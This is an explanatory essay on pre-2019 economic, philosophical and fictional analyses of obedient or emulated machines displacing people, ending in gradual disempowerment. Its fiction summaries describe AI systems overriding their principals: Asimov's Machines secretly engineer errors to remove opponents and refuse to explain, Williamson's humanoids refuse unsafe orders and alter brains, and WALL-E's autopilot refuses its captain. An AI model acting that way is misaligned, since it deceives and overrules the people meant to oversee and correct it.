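# Analyses before 2019 of competitive futures in which machines stay under control

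## What it means to assume that machines stay under control

Since the nineteenth century, novelists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked what would happen to people if machines could do most human work. Much of this writing is about machines that turn against their makers. A smaller part is about worlds where many owners, firms, states or minds compete, and where the machines either do what their owners want or are copies of human minds with human motives. No machine seizes power in these accounts, but the predictions still range from a population of rich retirees living on their investments to a wealthy civilisation with nobody in it whose welfare matters.

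Much AI safety research aims to make machines do what people intend. If the more pessimistic of the earlier writers were right, a separate problem would remain even if that research succeeded. Judging whether they were right requires knowing what each of them meant by "control", because they did not all mean the same thing.

### Obedience, ownership and welfare

A farmer's new tractor ploughs the field he chooses, to the depth he sets, so it does what its operator intends. This is true whether he owns the tractor or leases it from a company that supplies the whole county and sets the rent. Someone could know that the tractor does what the farmer intends, and who owns it, and still not know how the labourers who used to plough are doing. They may have found better-paid work in town, or no work at all.

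It takes one argument to get from "the machine is under control" to "people are in control", and another to get from there to "people will be fine", though people often skip both. *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's summary of part of a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a case where control of the machines does not ensure that people will be fine. Bostrom supposed that cheap substitutes for human workers are introduced rapidly, with little regulation and strong protection of property. Human wages then fall to about the price of the substitutes, possibly below what a human needs to live on, while capital earns all of a very large income. People who own capital become very rich, and people who own none depend on charity or redistribution, even though every machine may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

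Owning the machines does not guarantee a good result. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one prominent reading, this contributed to the outbreak and scope of a war that left those same governments among the losers. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

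### The main terms

A *controllable machine* does what its owner or operator intends, as the tractor does. Later writers call this property *intent alignment*, although their definition is slightly weaker. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano counted an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. By this definition, an assistant who buys apples for an employer, wrongly believing that the employer prefers them to oranges, is still aligned. Christiano kept the definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a similar "agent alignment problem", which is how to create agents that behave in accordance with their user's intentions. The older writers usually made the stronger assumption that machines both try to do what the owner wants and succeed. Under either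 definition, a machine can serve an owner whose wishes are bad for everyone else.

A *multipolar outcome* is a future in which no single agent or alliance holds decisive power and many powerful agents interact. Forty farmers who pump from one aquifer, with no authority above them, are a small-scale example. Each might prefer that all of them pump less, yet each loses by cutting back alone. A water board that all forty had to obey could fix the total. The equivalent for a whole world is a *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone had reason to adopt and enforce. On Bostrom's account, all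 singletons can solve global coordination problems. The drawback is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too.

An *emulation* is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that brain would. The older term is "upload", and the economist Robin Hanson later used "em". Similarly, a program can let a laptop run games written for an old console by reproducing the console's basic operations, even if nobody involved understands how the games work. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) described how engineers could do this for a brain. They would scan its structure in detail, then run a model of its small parts and the local rules by which those parts change one another's states. They would not need to know why the arrangement produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom stressed that the technology was only theoretical.

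A *Malthusian condition*, named after the political economist Thomas Malthus, is a state in which population grows as fast as resources allow, so that typical income stays near *subsistence*, the lowest income at which a worker can keep running. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, as it has for humans for about two centuries. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) attributed this escape to people not wanting as many children as they could support, and to the long time it takes to make and raise a child. Emulations would remove the delay because each copy starts as an adult, and Bostrom thought their number could double in days or less. Suppose output doubles every four weeks, which would be extremely fast, while the population doubles every week. After four weeks, output has doubled but the population is sixteen times as large, so average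 income has fallen to an eighth of what it was, and it keeps falling until few can afford another copy.

An emulation needs hardware and electricity to subsist. These could cost far less than food and housing, so a wage that keeps an emulation running may not keep a human alive.

A machine is a *complement* to labour if it raises the value of human work, and a *substitute* if it does the work instead. An electric drill complements a carpenter; a machine that builds the whole cabinet replaces him. A little algebra shows why so much depends on the difference. In a note to his 1994 essay on uploads, Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, took output to be roughly a product of powers of labour and other capital. With illustrative exponents this is

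Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, K capital and L labour. The value of an extra hour of work is then 0.6 × (K/L)^0.4, which rises as capital accumulates. More machines mean higher wages, and halving the workforce would cut output by about a third. Now suppose that M machine workers can do everything the L human workers do, equally well. The term L becomes L + M, an extra human adds no more than an extra machine, and no employer has reason to pay a human more than the machine costs.

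Economists disagree about whether that second situation will ever arrive. Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, expected smart machines to always complement some people, though not the same people as before. In his version, those who work well with machines become extremely wealthy and employ others as coaches, companions and what he called personal servants. Wages then depend on the rich continuing to want human company and attention.

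### Three ways of assuming control

Some authors stipulate control in order to isolate another problem. In 2004, Bostrom listed self-enhancing AI with an ill-conceived goal system among the dangers that could suddenly end the human world. He then supposed that no sudden cataclysm occurs and asked what long competition might do to everything people value. Hanson stipulated control by calling the AIs "loyal". He wrote that having loyal human-level AIs could be like owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as oneself, and that there would be hardly any point in working. Authors who stipulate control claim that a certain result follows if control holds, not that control is likely or easy.

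Control, or something close to it, can also result from how a machine is made. The standard example is Hanson's uploads. An upload gets its wants from the person whose brain was copied, so a copy of a contract lawyer starts with that lawyer's skills, attachments and scruples. This avoids the problem of specifying a machine's goals but does not solve it.

Much other writing, including most economic work on automation, assumes control only implicitly. It treats a machine as capital, like a loom, with no aims that could differ from its owner's. These implicit cases need more careful reading than the other two. An author who never considered a disobedient machine should not be credited with arguing that obedience is insufficient. The reasoning may still be relevant, though. If no step requires a machine to act against its owner, the conclusion does not depend on a failure of control.

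### Why an emulation is not a controlled tool

A free emulation acts on its own intentions rather than an owner's, so strictly speaking it is not a controllable machine. In Hanson's account, an upload decides whether to allow a copy of itself by weighing the wages the copy could earn, the loan for the copy's hardware and whether the copy's life would be worth living. Hanson did foresee that uploads could be coerced, with pirated copies tortured into slave labour, but he treated this as a crime against them and a reason for them to be "somewhat paranoid about security".

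Peace with uploads depends on roughly the same things as peace among people. Hanson asked why short people do not rise up tonight and kill all the tall people. He answered that short people live among tall people and have friends among them, and that a group which starts such killing cannot know who will be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, and slaves and other sharply segregated classes have rebelled. He therefore recommended that uploads live, work, lend and trade alongside everyone else, and thought it might be especially unwise to treat them as property. This argument relies on an analogy with human societies, and it weakens as uploads come to differ from ordinary people. Hanson himself expected competition to change the prevailing values among uploads quickly, so a population that starts with human motives may not keep them.

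Whether people in general live well also depends on whether emulations count as people. Hanson conceded that some would doubt whether an upload feels anything, but noted that it must act just as if it does. Bostrom saw no fundamental moral difference between a mind on neurons and a mind on silicon. He thought a world would be worthless if it contained no conscious being whose welfare matters. On that view, a future with few biological humans and billions of contented emulations could be good. Someone who counts only biological humans would consider the same future a disaster, and this difference explains some of the disagreement about the older literature.

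### The 2025 claim and five questions for earlier authors

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human labour and thought. As AI replaces these, people could gradually lose influence over all three without any AI seizing power. The loss might be relative, with people still well off but no longer in control, or absolute, with people struggling to meet basic needs. They therefore concluded that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this.

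To see how much of this earlier authors anticipated, one can put the same five questions to each of them.

1. Who loses? It may be workers without capital, or all biological humans, or, as in Bostrom's 2004 essay, every being whose welfare counts.

2. By what mechanism? Falling wages, unlimited copying and an arms race between states are different processes. They run at different speeds, and a law that stops one may do nothing about another.

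3. Do owners of capital stay safe? Hanson thought that ordinary people with well-spread investments could stop working and keep getting richer, while their descendants became "a rich but marginalized lineage". Kulveit and colleagues allowed that competition for land, energy and raw materials could put even necessities out of reach.

4. Does political power survive once people are no longer needed as workers? Kulveit and colleagues doubted it, since a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Hanson still expected voters to press politicians for protection, though he noted that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification once a voter can be copied.

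5. What remedy does the author propose? Hanson's advice to individuals was to diversify their assets. Bostrom argued that, under certain conditions, only a singleton could avert disaster, and a reader who fears world government more than competition will find that remedy worse than the problem.

### Early 2019 as a dividing line

The older literature has a fairly natural end point on 11 February 2019, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a "structural perspective" to the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse, to cover harm that comes from the way a technology changes incentives. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits their article with introducing the idea. AI policy now had a category that could include many of the worries previously scattered across economics, philosophy and fiction.

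Five weeks later, on 17 March, Christiano published *What failure looks like*. Part of it closely resembles the older forecasts. Machine learning helps institutions more with goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, than with the goals people actually have, such as preventing crime. People grow richer for a while, but human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is going. Christiano, however, was describing what happens if intent alignment remains unsolved, so that machines do not quite do what people want. From then on, an author who predicted a slow loss of human influence might be assuming either that machines stay under control or that they don't.

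## Early warnings that obedient machines could still displace people, 1863 to 2000

### Ricardo's machine and Butler's attendants

David Ricardo, one of the founders of classical economics, believed for most of his career that labour-saving machinery helped every class. He thought a capitalist who dismissed workers in one trade would use the same capital to employ as many in another. In 1821 he retracted this view in a chapter added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He conceded that machinery is often very injurious to labourers, and that their suspicion of it did not rest on prejudice.

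In his example, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is in food and other necessaries, which he uses to pay his workers. In an ordinary year they produce necessaries worth £15,000, and he consumes the extra £2,000 as profit. One year he has half of them build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500. After he takes his usual £2,000, only £5,500 is left to pay wages, down from £13,000, so more than half the workers lose their jobs. The capitalist has no reason to object, because his capital and profit are the same as before.

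The argument works because profit can rise while total output falls. Owners adopt whatever raises profit, but Ricardo thought that the number of people a country can employ depends on total output. The example does not require the machine to malfunction. He made the same point with animals. A farmer with a hundred men will replace fifty of them with horses if he gets a larger return by feeding those men's food to horses.

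Ricardo did not expect machinery to cause lasting ruin. He had imagined a sudden invention, whereas real ones arrive gradually, and cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and hire again. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and no longer employ workers at home. Capital invested in machines at home would always employ some people, since the machines needed people to make and operate them. Later writers on automation questioned whether machines would always need people for this.

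In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, still took human control of machines for granted, and worried instead that people were increasingly serving them. *Darwin Among the Machines*, his half-joking letter to a Christchurch newspaper, applied the new theory of evolution to engines and clocks. People keep and improve the machines that serve them, and this makes machines develop far faster than animals do through natural selection. Meanwhile, more and more people spend their lives tending machines. Butler only hints at why they do it, in a phrase about attendants "whose business and interest it will be" to keep the machines supplied. A stoker on a steamship, for example, feeds the engine because the owner pays him, and the owner pays him because the ship earns money, though neither wants engines to rule the world.

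Butler thought that people would become to machines what dogs and horses are to people, and would probably be better off for it. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed and repair them and help them reproduce. He then called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, it proved that human servitude had already begun.

Taken literally, Butler's letter overreaches, because people can maintain something without being its servants, as a householder does when he patches his roof every year. His closing test, whether people could still give the machines up, is more serious because it applies whatever the machines are like. His reassurance that machines would treat people kindly is weaker, since it depends on machines continuing to need people. He allowed that machines might eventually reproduce without help, because people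 had an interest in bringing this about, but he did not consider whether the kindness would then continue.

### Wiener's labour argument and his control argument

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He made two arguments about automatic machines that readers often treat as one, partly because he compared the machines to slaves in both.

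One argument is that machines could replace workers and hold down wages, as slaves do. A slave's owner pays only for upkeep, so a free worker who offers the same service cannot charge much more. Wiener (1948) observed in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, that an American labourer with a pick and shovel could not live on any wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He argued that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the next would devalue the brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters had survived the first. But once the change was complete, a person of average ability or less would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

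Wiener said that the key word was competition. In a society that did not judge the machines by the money they saved, they might free people from unpleasant work. He therefore attributed the danger to the market in which the machines would be used. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) repeated that the automatic machine is the economic equivalent of slave labour, and predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like a pleasant joke. He made exceptions for the corner garage, which was too small to justify the cost of the equipment, and for farm labour, which was too varied and spread out to feel the full pressure of the automatic machine.

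He also acted on the argument by refusing to advise a large corporation on automatic control and writing to Walter Reuther, the president of the American car workers' union. In the letter, which is online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he guessed that a critical situation would arise within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war sped up the work. He offered to support the union if it wanted to suppress the technology. He also suggested that the union could help produce the machines and secure the profits for an organisation dedicated to the benefit of labour. Under this second plan, wages might still fall, but a share of ownership was meant to replace them.

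The crisis had not come by 1969, the end of Wiener's twenty years, when American unemployment averaged about 3.5 per cent. This counts against his estimate of how soon machines could take over routine judgement. It also points to a gap in the slave analogy, which leaves out the new jobs that appear where machines complement people. The analogy would hold if machines could do every job more cheaply than people. Wiener had grown less gloomy by 1954, when he reported in the revised edition of his book that he had met business managers who took their social obligations seriously.

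Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, also argued that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He noted that after ten to twenty hours of play and training, checkers programs could already beat the people who wrote them. Machines also act faster than people can follow, so an operator may not learn that something is wrong until it is too late to intervene. In his example, a factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner by filling warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy. He compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son.

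Here the slave illustrates a different problem. Masters want slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener thought they could not fully be both. A clever Greek slave must often have run the affairs of his duller Roman owner. In the wage argument, the slave threatens free workers because he reliably does what he is told. Completely solving the problem of purposes would not reduce the wage problem and might make it worse, since a factory owner has more reason to replace staff with a machine that never misunderstands him.

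Wiener came close to joining the two arguments when he wrote about organisations. He argued that an organisation that uses people as cogs is also a machine, even though its parts are flesh and blood, and that people who leave their decisions to a corporation or an army run the same risk as people who leave them to a computer. On this view, a perfectly obedient machine that belongs to a badly directed company may still serve the wrong goal.

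### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, gave a memorable version of the wage argument. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable* (Leontief 1979) used horses to show how odd it is to measure productivity as output divided by hours of labour. His later example was a telephone exchange that replaces 1,500 operators with automatic switches. Output per operator rises as the operators leave, and becomes infinite when the last one goes. Rising output per worker therefore does not show that employers still need the workers.

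Leontief set out the full argument in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. For two centuries, he wrote, machines had replaced muscle but needed people to guide them. Demand for this mental work grew, and competition among employers raised wages. Because computers take over the mental work as well, he expected the same competition to begin pushing wages down. In principle, he argued, a machine can replace any worker who follows specific instructions. He thought it no more certain that displaced workers would find jobs in another industry, as economists often claimed, than that horses displaced from farms and transport would find some other use.

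Leontief considered two escapes for workers. They could accept lower pay, just as farmers might have delayed buying tractors by feeding their horses fewer oats. But tractors kept improving, while a horse can't live on less than a certain amount of food, and Leontief thought human wages would reach their lower limit even sooner. Workers could also move into services, as millions were doing. He expected this movement to slow once services made up most of the economy, perhaps 60, 70 or even 90 per cent of output. Computers were also entering services faster than they had entered the old heavy industries. Creative imagination seemed to him irreplaceable, but he thought only a few people's imagination has wide value to others, so it would not have helped most workers.

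The evidence since then is mixed. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that American unemployment was above 10 per cent when Leontief published a similar essay in September 1982, and later fell to 5.5 per cent or lower in several periods. Unemployment did not rise steadily, but income inequality did increase. The post also criticizes Leontief for saying little about the new goods and industries that technology creates. This is a fair criticism of him as a forecaster, but it does not settle what would happen if machines could also staff the new industries.

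The comparison with horses shows that a market does not guarantee every kind of worker a living. A horse in 1950 could still pull a cart, and at a low enough price somebody would have wanted it to. Under the general principle that economists call comparative advantage, even someone who is worse at everything can gain by specialising and trading. But the principle implies only that the work will have some price, which may be less than the cost of oats and a stable. Bostrom later used figures on the fall in horse numbers to make a similar point.

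The comparison overlooks the most important differences between people and horses. Farm horses did little except pull, so one invention could replace them, whereas people do thousands of different things and can learn new ones. Applying the comparison to people assumes that machines will eventually do nearly all of these things. Horses also owned nothing, so they could not receive income from tractors, and they had no say in politics. Leontief noted this last difference, joking that if horses had been able to join the Republicans or Democrats, Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget.

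His own remedies rest on these differences. He wanted to spread the remaining work through shorter weeks, longer holidays and earlier retirement, and to make up the lost income with public transfers. He did not want employers to raise hourly pay to compensate, because that would bring in machines sooner. His model was an Iowa farming family who had once worked 75 or 80 hours a week with horses and now worked far less, with expensive equipment. Their earnings from labour had hardly risen and might have fallen, but the change was painless because the same family also received the income from capital, which more than made up for it.

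As Conversable Economist points out, that family was unusual. Farming employed 25 to 30 per cent of American workers in the 1930s and 2 to 3 per cent by 1982, so about nine in ten of the family's neighbours had left the land. They survived because they could find other work. Without it, their survival would have depended on owning something or being able to vote themselves an income. Leontief did not ask whether their votes would still have power once the state no longer needed their labour.

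### Moravec's taxed robot industries

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a future in which all human welfare would depend on that vote. In *Mind Children* (1988) he argued that nations and firms face competitive pressure much as organisms do. If automation is more efficient than manual labour, the societies that adopt it will grow richer and outlast the rest, so no country could safely opt out. This argument extends Ricardo's warning about capital going abroad from a country's prosperity to its survival.

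*Robot* (1999) describes a completely free market in which fully automated companies would compete for matter, energy and space, bidding up prices until people could not afford to live. No company would need to intend this. A family could starve because a factory had offered more for the land that grew the family's food. Moravec thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robot industries and paying the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. Laws would also require the companies to behave well towards people.

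The scheme answers the problem of starvation in paradise without requiring everyone to own shares. But it makes the whole population depend on one institution, which would have to keep control of firms richer and more capable than its citizens. Moravec expected machines to succeed humanity eventually, but he regarded them as its children and was not much troubled.

### Joy, Kaczynski and the two branches

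Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was troubled by the views of Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and took issue with them in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. While reading an advance copy of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Joy was half persuaded by a quoted passage before he learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

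The author was Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, a former mathematics professor who killed three people and injured 23 others with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. The injured included Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. The passage came from a manifesto that *The Washington Post* printed in 1995 after Kaczynski threatened further killings. Joy called him a murderer and considered him criminally insane, but thought the reasoning in this one passage still needed an answer. Most parts of that reasoning were older than Kaczynski.

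The passage describes two possible futures in which machines can do everything better than people can. In the first, people delegate one decision after another because the machines' choices give better results, until society is too complex for any human to run. People never choose to hand over power, and the machines never seize it, but by then turning them off would amount to suicide. In the second, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work, so the rest of humanity is superfluous. A ruthless elite might kill them, and a milder one might persuade them to have fewer children until they died out. A kind elite would keep everyone fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, but with about as much freedom as domestic animals.

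The drift branch describes a real mechanism, since each step can be sensible for the person who takes it. It closely resembles Butler's test of whether people could still destroy their machines. But people can still direct a system that they cannot switch off. No modern city could do without electricity for a month, but its voters and regulators can change who supplies the power and on what terms. People would lose control in the fuller sense if they could no longer tell good results from bad, or could no longer replace one system with another. Kaczynski gave a reason to expect that people would lose the ability to make the decisions themselves, but much less reason to think that they could not judge the outcomes. Wiener's point about speed, however, suggests that their judgement might come too late.

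The elite branch has a larger gap. Kaczynski wrote that a tiny elite would control the large systems because one already does, but this leaves out every arrangement in which control or income is widely shared, such as Wiener's union-owned machines, Leontief's transfers and Moravec's pensions. These arrangements might not last, but the argument should consider them. An elite also would not necessarily want to be rid of people it did not need. If machines made food and housing very cheap, supporting everyone would cost the elite little, unless rival elites were competing for the same resources and each feared falling behind. The two branches can also occur together, because an elite may come to depend on its machines as completely as everyone else.

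Kaczynski found even the kindest outcome intolerable, because he believed that people need to reach serious goals by their own effort. Leontief had earlier answered a version of this objection by remarking that idleness did not seem to have demoralised the Victorian upper classes, some of whom hunted or went into politics while others wrote great poetry. But those people were in charge of the country, so their example suggests only that people can live well without having to earn a living, not that they can do so without power.

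Joy most feared technologies that could copy themselves, such as engineered organisms and microscopic robots, and he proposed that humanity give up research into the most dangerous of them. Wiener had considered abandoning his own field in the 1940s but decided that doing so would only leave the work to less scrupulous engineers.

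## Fiction about obedient machines and people left idle or powerless, 1909 to 2008

Novelists described both of Kaczynski's futures decades before he did. In 1909 E. M. Forster imagined a population that could not survive without its machines, and in 1952 Kurt Vonnegut imagined managers and engineers who no longer needed most other people's work. In these stories and several others, the machines do roughly what they were built to do, and people still lose something they value.

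Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", belongs in this group only in part, because its robots eventually revolt and kill almost everyone. But people are in trouble before the revolt, for reasons that don't require any robot to disobey. They have stopped working and having children, and governments have bought robots to use as soldiers. A director of the company that sells the robots all over the world says that demand controlled its output, because the whole world wanted them.

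### Loss of purpose and loss of power

These stories often combine two complaints. People lose purpose when nothing they do is needed or seems worth doing. They lose power when they can no longer affect the decisions that shape their lives, including the decision to live differently. A bored lottery winner may have lost purpose, but she can still vote, move house or look for a job. A conscript in an army kitchen does work that hundreds of people rely on, but he cannot leave. An evening class might help her, but it would not give him any more control over his life.

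A story can show that a future is possible, in the weak sense that its parts fit together. It can also describe a mechanism in enough detail for readers to check whether each step follows from motives that people and organisations really have, or whether the plot depends on nobody doing the obvious thing. It cannot show that the future is likely, because the author chooses what happens and can leave out whatever would have prevented it.

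### People who cannot repair what they depend on

In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), nearly everyone lives in identical underground rooms, where they press buttons to get food, music and medicine and to see their friends' faces. A worldwide system called the Machine provides all this, and for a long time it works well. The engineers who understood it have died, leaving full directions, and each of their successors has mastered only a part. As people learn their own duties better, they understand their neighbours' duties less, until nobody understands the whole system.

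When faults appear, residents complain to one committee, which promises to forward the complaint to another. The residents then get used to the faults. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, comes to hear the gasps in her recordings as part of the melody. When the beds fail to appear, a committee admits that the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, itself needs repair. Finally the light and air give out. The people underground die, while a few exiles are said to survive on the surface.

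No one understands the whole of Forster's Machine, but the same is true of a large modern company. Companies usually keep going because some employees are employed to trace faults between departments. Forster's residents have given that job to a machine too, which makes the collapse more believable. But the collapse also depends on there being only one Machine. If there had been two, the residents of the failing one might have moved to the other or borrowed its engineers.

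In Forster's story, a Central Committee can punish people with exile, which is normally fatal, and can refuse them permission to have children. But neither the committee nor anyone else controls where the society is going. Forster did not blame the committee for the decline. He wrote that it announced each change but was giving way to pressure whose source no one knew.

Vashti has lectures to give and several thousand acquaintances, believes she is growing more spiritual, and does not feel useless. Her son Kuno, however, complains that people made the Machine to do their will and can no longer make it do so. When he tells her he found a way of his own to the surface, she does not understand the phrase. The critic Paul March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, connects the story with our shrinking ability to imagine and share an alternative reality. If that is right, people can lose power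 without complaining, and asking them whether they are satisfied would not reveal the loss.

Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008) puts a similar population on a spaceship. The corporation Buy n Large sent people into space while robots cleaned up the rubbish covering the Earth. Seven centuries later, their descendants float in reclining chairs, watching screens and drinking their meals, and have grown too heavy and weak to walk easily. Even the captain has almost nothing to do. When a probe brings back a living plant, he realises that people could go home, but the autopilot refuses to take them. It is following a secret order from the company's chief executive, who decided centuries earlier that the Earth was beyond saving.

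The autopilot does what its owner intended, but he is long dead, and his order leaves no one alive able to make the ship's most important decision. The passengers recover much more easily than Forster's characters could have. The captain learns about farming from the ship's computer, struggles to his feet and switches the autopilot off by hand. He can do this only because the designers left a switch and the records survived.

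### Guardians that nobody can overrule

In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), Underhill sells household robots in a small town until much better ones, called humanoids, arrive from another planet. Their prime directive is "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". The humanoids take over all the work, then forbid people to drive, play rough sports or do anything else that might hurt them. They operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy.

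Underhill's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids to stop people from killing one another in wars. Because he did not trust people, he made sure that nobody could alter the directive. He tries to destroy the machines and fails. After they operate on him, he is cheerful and believes that his memories of inventing them were a delusion. Underhill quickly assures the humanoids that he is happy too.

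The directive's requirements to obey people and to protect them conflict whenever someone gives an order that involves danger, and the humanoids always put protection first. They are therefore not controllable machines in the sense used here, since neither their users nor their inventor can make them obey an order they consider unsafe. Sledge's mistake resembles the one in Wiener's bottle factory. Williamson later recalled worrying that well-intentioned inventions might have disastrous long-term consequences.

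The same mechanism can work without robots. If inspectors judge a care home only by how many residents fall, the manager can improve the figures by locking the garden. The residents will be safer, although some of them would rather risk a fall than give up their walk. Williamson's humanoids apply the same policy to everyone, and there is no inspector to appeal to. People in this story lose their purpose because they have first lost the power to refuse help. The operations then make them content again without giving back that power, so their happiness is a poor measure of what they have lost.

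Isaac Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950) is a clearer case of lost power, because almost everyone in it still has a purpose. In 2052 four computers, called the Machines, plan the economies of the world's four regions. People still run factories, hold office and argue about politics. War and unemployment have almost disappeared. Then small errors appear. The steel industry produces 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule.

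Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, suspects that opponents of the Machines are disobeying their instructions. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, agrees, but points out that the Machines would allow for disobedience in their calculations. She concludes that the Machines are causing the errors deliberately, so that their opponents lose influential jobs and cannot endanger a system that protects humanity. Asimov's robots must never harm a human being, and the Machines have extended this rule to humanity as a whole, which lets them do slight harm to a few people. They will not explain themselves, because an explanation might also do harm.

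Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, since people were always at the mercy of economic and social forces they did not understand. Her reply is serious, because many people in 1950 had lived through a depression and two world wars they had done nothing to cause. But people who suffer from impersonal forces can organise, learn and try again, whereas the Machines identify their organised opponents and have them moved to other jobs before the opposition becomes effective. Calvin may be right that the Machines mean well, but she infers this from the rules built into them, and no one, including her, can check their plans.

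### Idle workers and busy consumers

Kurt Vonnegut worked in public relations for General Electric, where he saw a computer-controlled machine cut engine parts that skilled machinists used to make. In his first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), engineers have recorded a master machinist's movements on tape, and the tape now runs the lathes without him. The main character, Paul Proteus, manages the factories in the town of Ilium and credits Wiener with the idea of a second industrial revolution.

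Managers and engineers live on one side of the river in Ilium and hold the jobs that matter. Most other people live on the opposite side, and those who cannot support themselves must join the army or a public works corps. Tests determine which side a young person will live on. A giant computer called EPICAC XIV works out what the country should produce, while the president makes speeches. The state and the planners make sure ordinary people have houses, appliances and medical care, but these people miss being useful. A visiting foreign ruler suggests asking EPICAC what people are for.

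They have also lost power, since they can do little about the tests or the plans. Vonnegut separates this loss from the loss of purpose through Proteus, who has high office and plenty of useful work but still finds his life empty.

Proteus joins a rebellion, and the rebels in Ilium smash the machines, as Butler had recommended. Almost at once, some of them start repairing a broken drinks machine, because they are good with their hands and enjoy the problem. This is one of the most convincing parts of the novel, because no one orders them to do it and no firm pays them. People who want to be useful will build things, including some that make other people less useful, so destroying the machines would not work for long while that motive remained.

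In Frederik Pohl's comic story *The Midas Plague* (1954), robots produce so much that the government makes everyone consume a quota. The burden falls on the poor, who have to live in huge houses, eat enormous meals and wear out piles of clothing, while the rich are allowed to live simply and work several days a week. Morey Fry, who is poor, can hardly keep up after he marries a judge's daughter who is not used to consuming so much, so he secretly has his robots wear out the clothes and tools for him. When the authorities discover this, they adopt his idea instead of punishing him.

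The story works better as a satire of an economy that measures its success by sales than as a literal account, because the plot depends on nobody taking the obvious step of producing less. Through Morey, who is busy all day, Pohl shows that activity does not give people purpose if they think it is pointless. The ending describes an economy in which robots make goods and other robots use them up, without meeting any human need. Later writers on self-sufficient automated firms took that possibility seriously.

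### The same robots with different owners

The American science writer Marshall Brain put his novel *Manna* online in 2003. Its central question is ownership, which gets little attention in the stories above. The novel begins at a chain of burger restaurants, where software called Manna replaces the managers and tells employees through headsets which bin to empty and when to say hello. The chain saves nearly $100 million a year on managers and another $150 million through better staffing and faster work, so its competitors must install similar software to keep up.

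The copies of Manna soon share records, so a worker dismissed by one employer for lateness may find that nobody else will hire him. Brain concluded that everyone under Manna would earn the minimum wage, because the alternative would be no wage at all. Unlike the workers in Wiener's wage argument, these people still do the jobs, but the software has made them easy to replace and made it hard for them to find other work. Brain's conclusion about wages is not quite secure, because firms with such detailed records would know who their best workers were, and one firm might gain by paying a little more to attract them. Brain's answer is that Manna directs each movement so closely that almost anyone can do the work.

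Cheap computer vision then allows robots to take over these jobs too, and about half of American workers do the kinds of service work that robots do best. The government houses the jobless in windowless dormitories, where each resident has a five-by-ten-foot room. The food is acceptable and the robots are always polite. If residents walk too far from the building, robots ask them to turn back, citing construction work or a rabid dog, and inject them with a sedative if they refuse.

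Brain answered the question that Leontief left open by supposing that the votes of the jobless would stop counting. Elections continue, but only candidates with the support of the rich can get on the ballot. Constant surveillance and robotic security forces make a riot impossible. Robots have an advantage besides cost, because human soldiers might refuse to fire on their own relatives. Brain did not explain how the rich gained control of the ballot while most people still had jobs and could strike, and his prediction about democracy depends heavily on that step.

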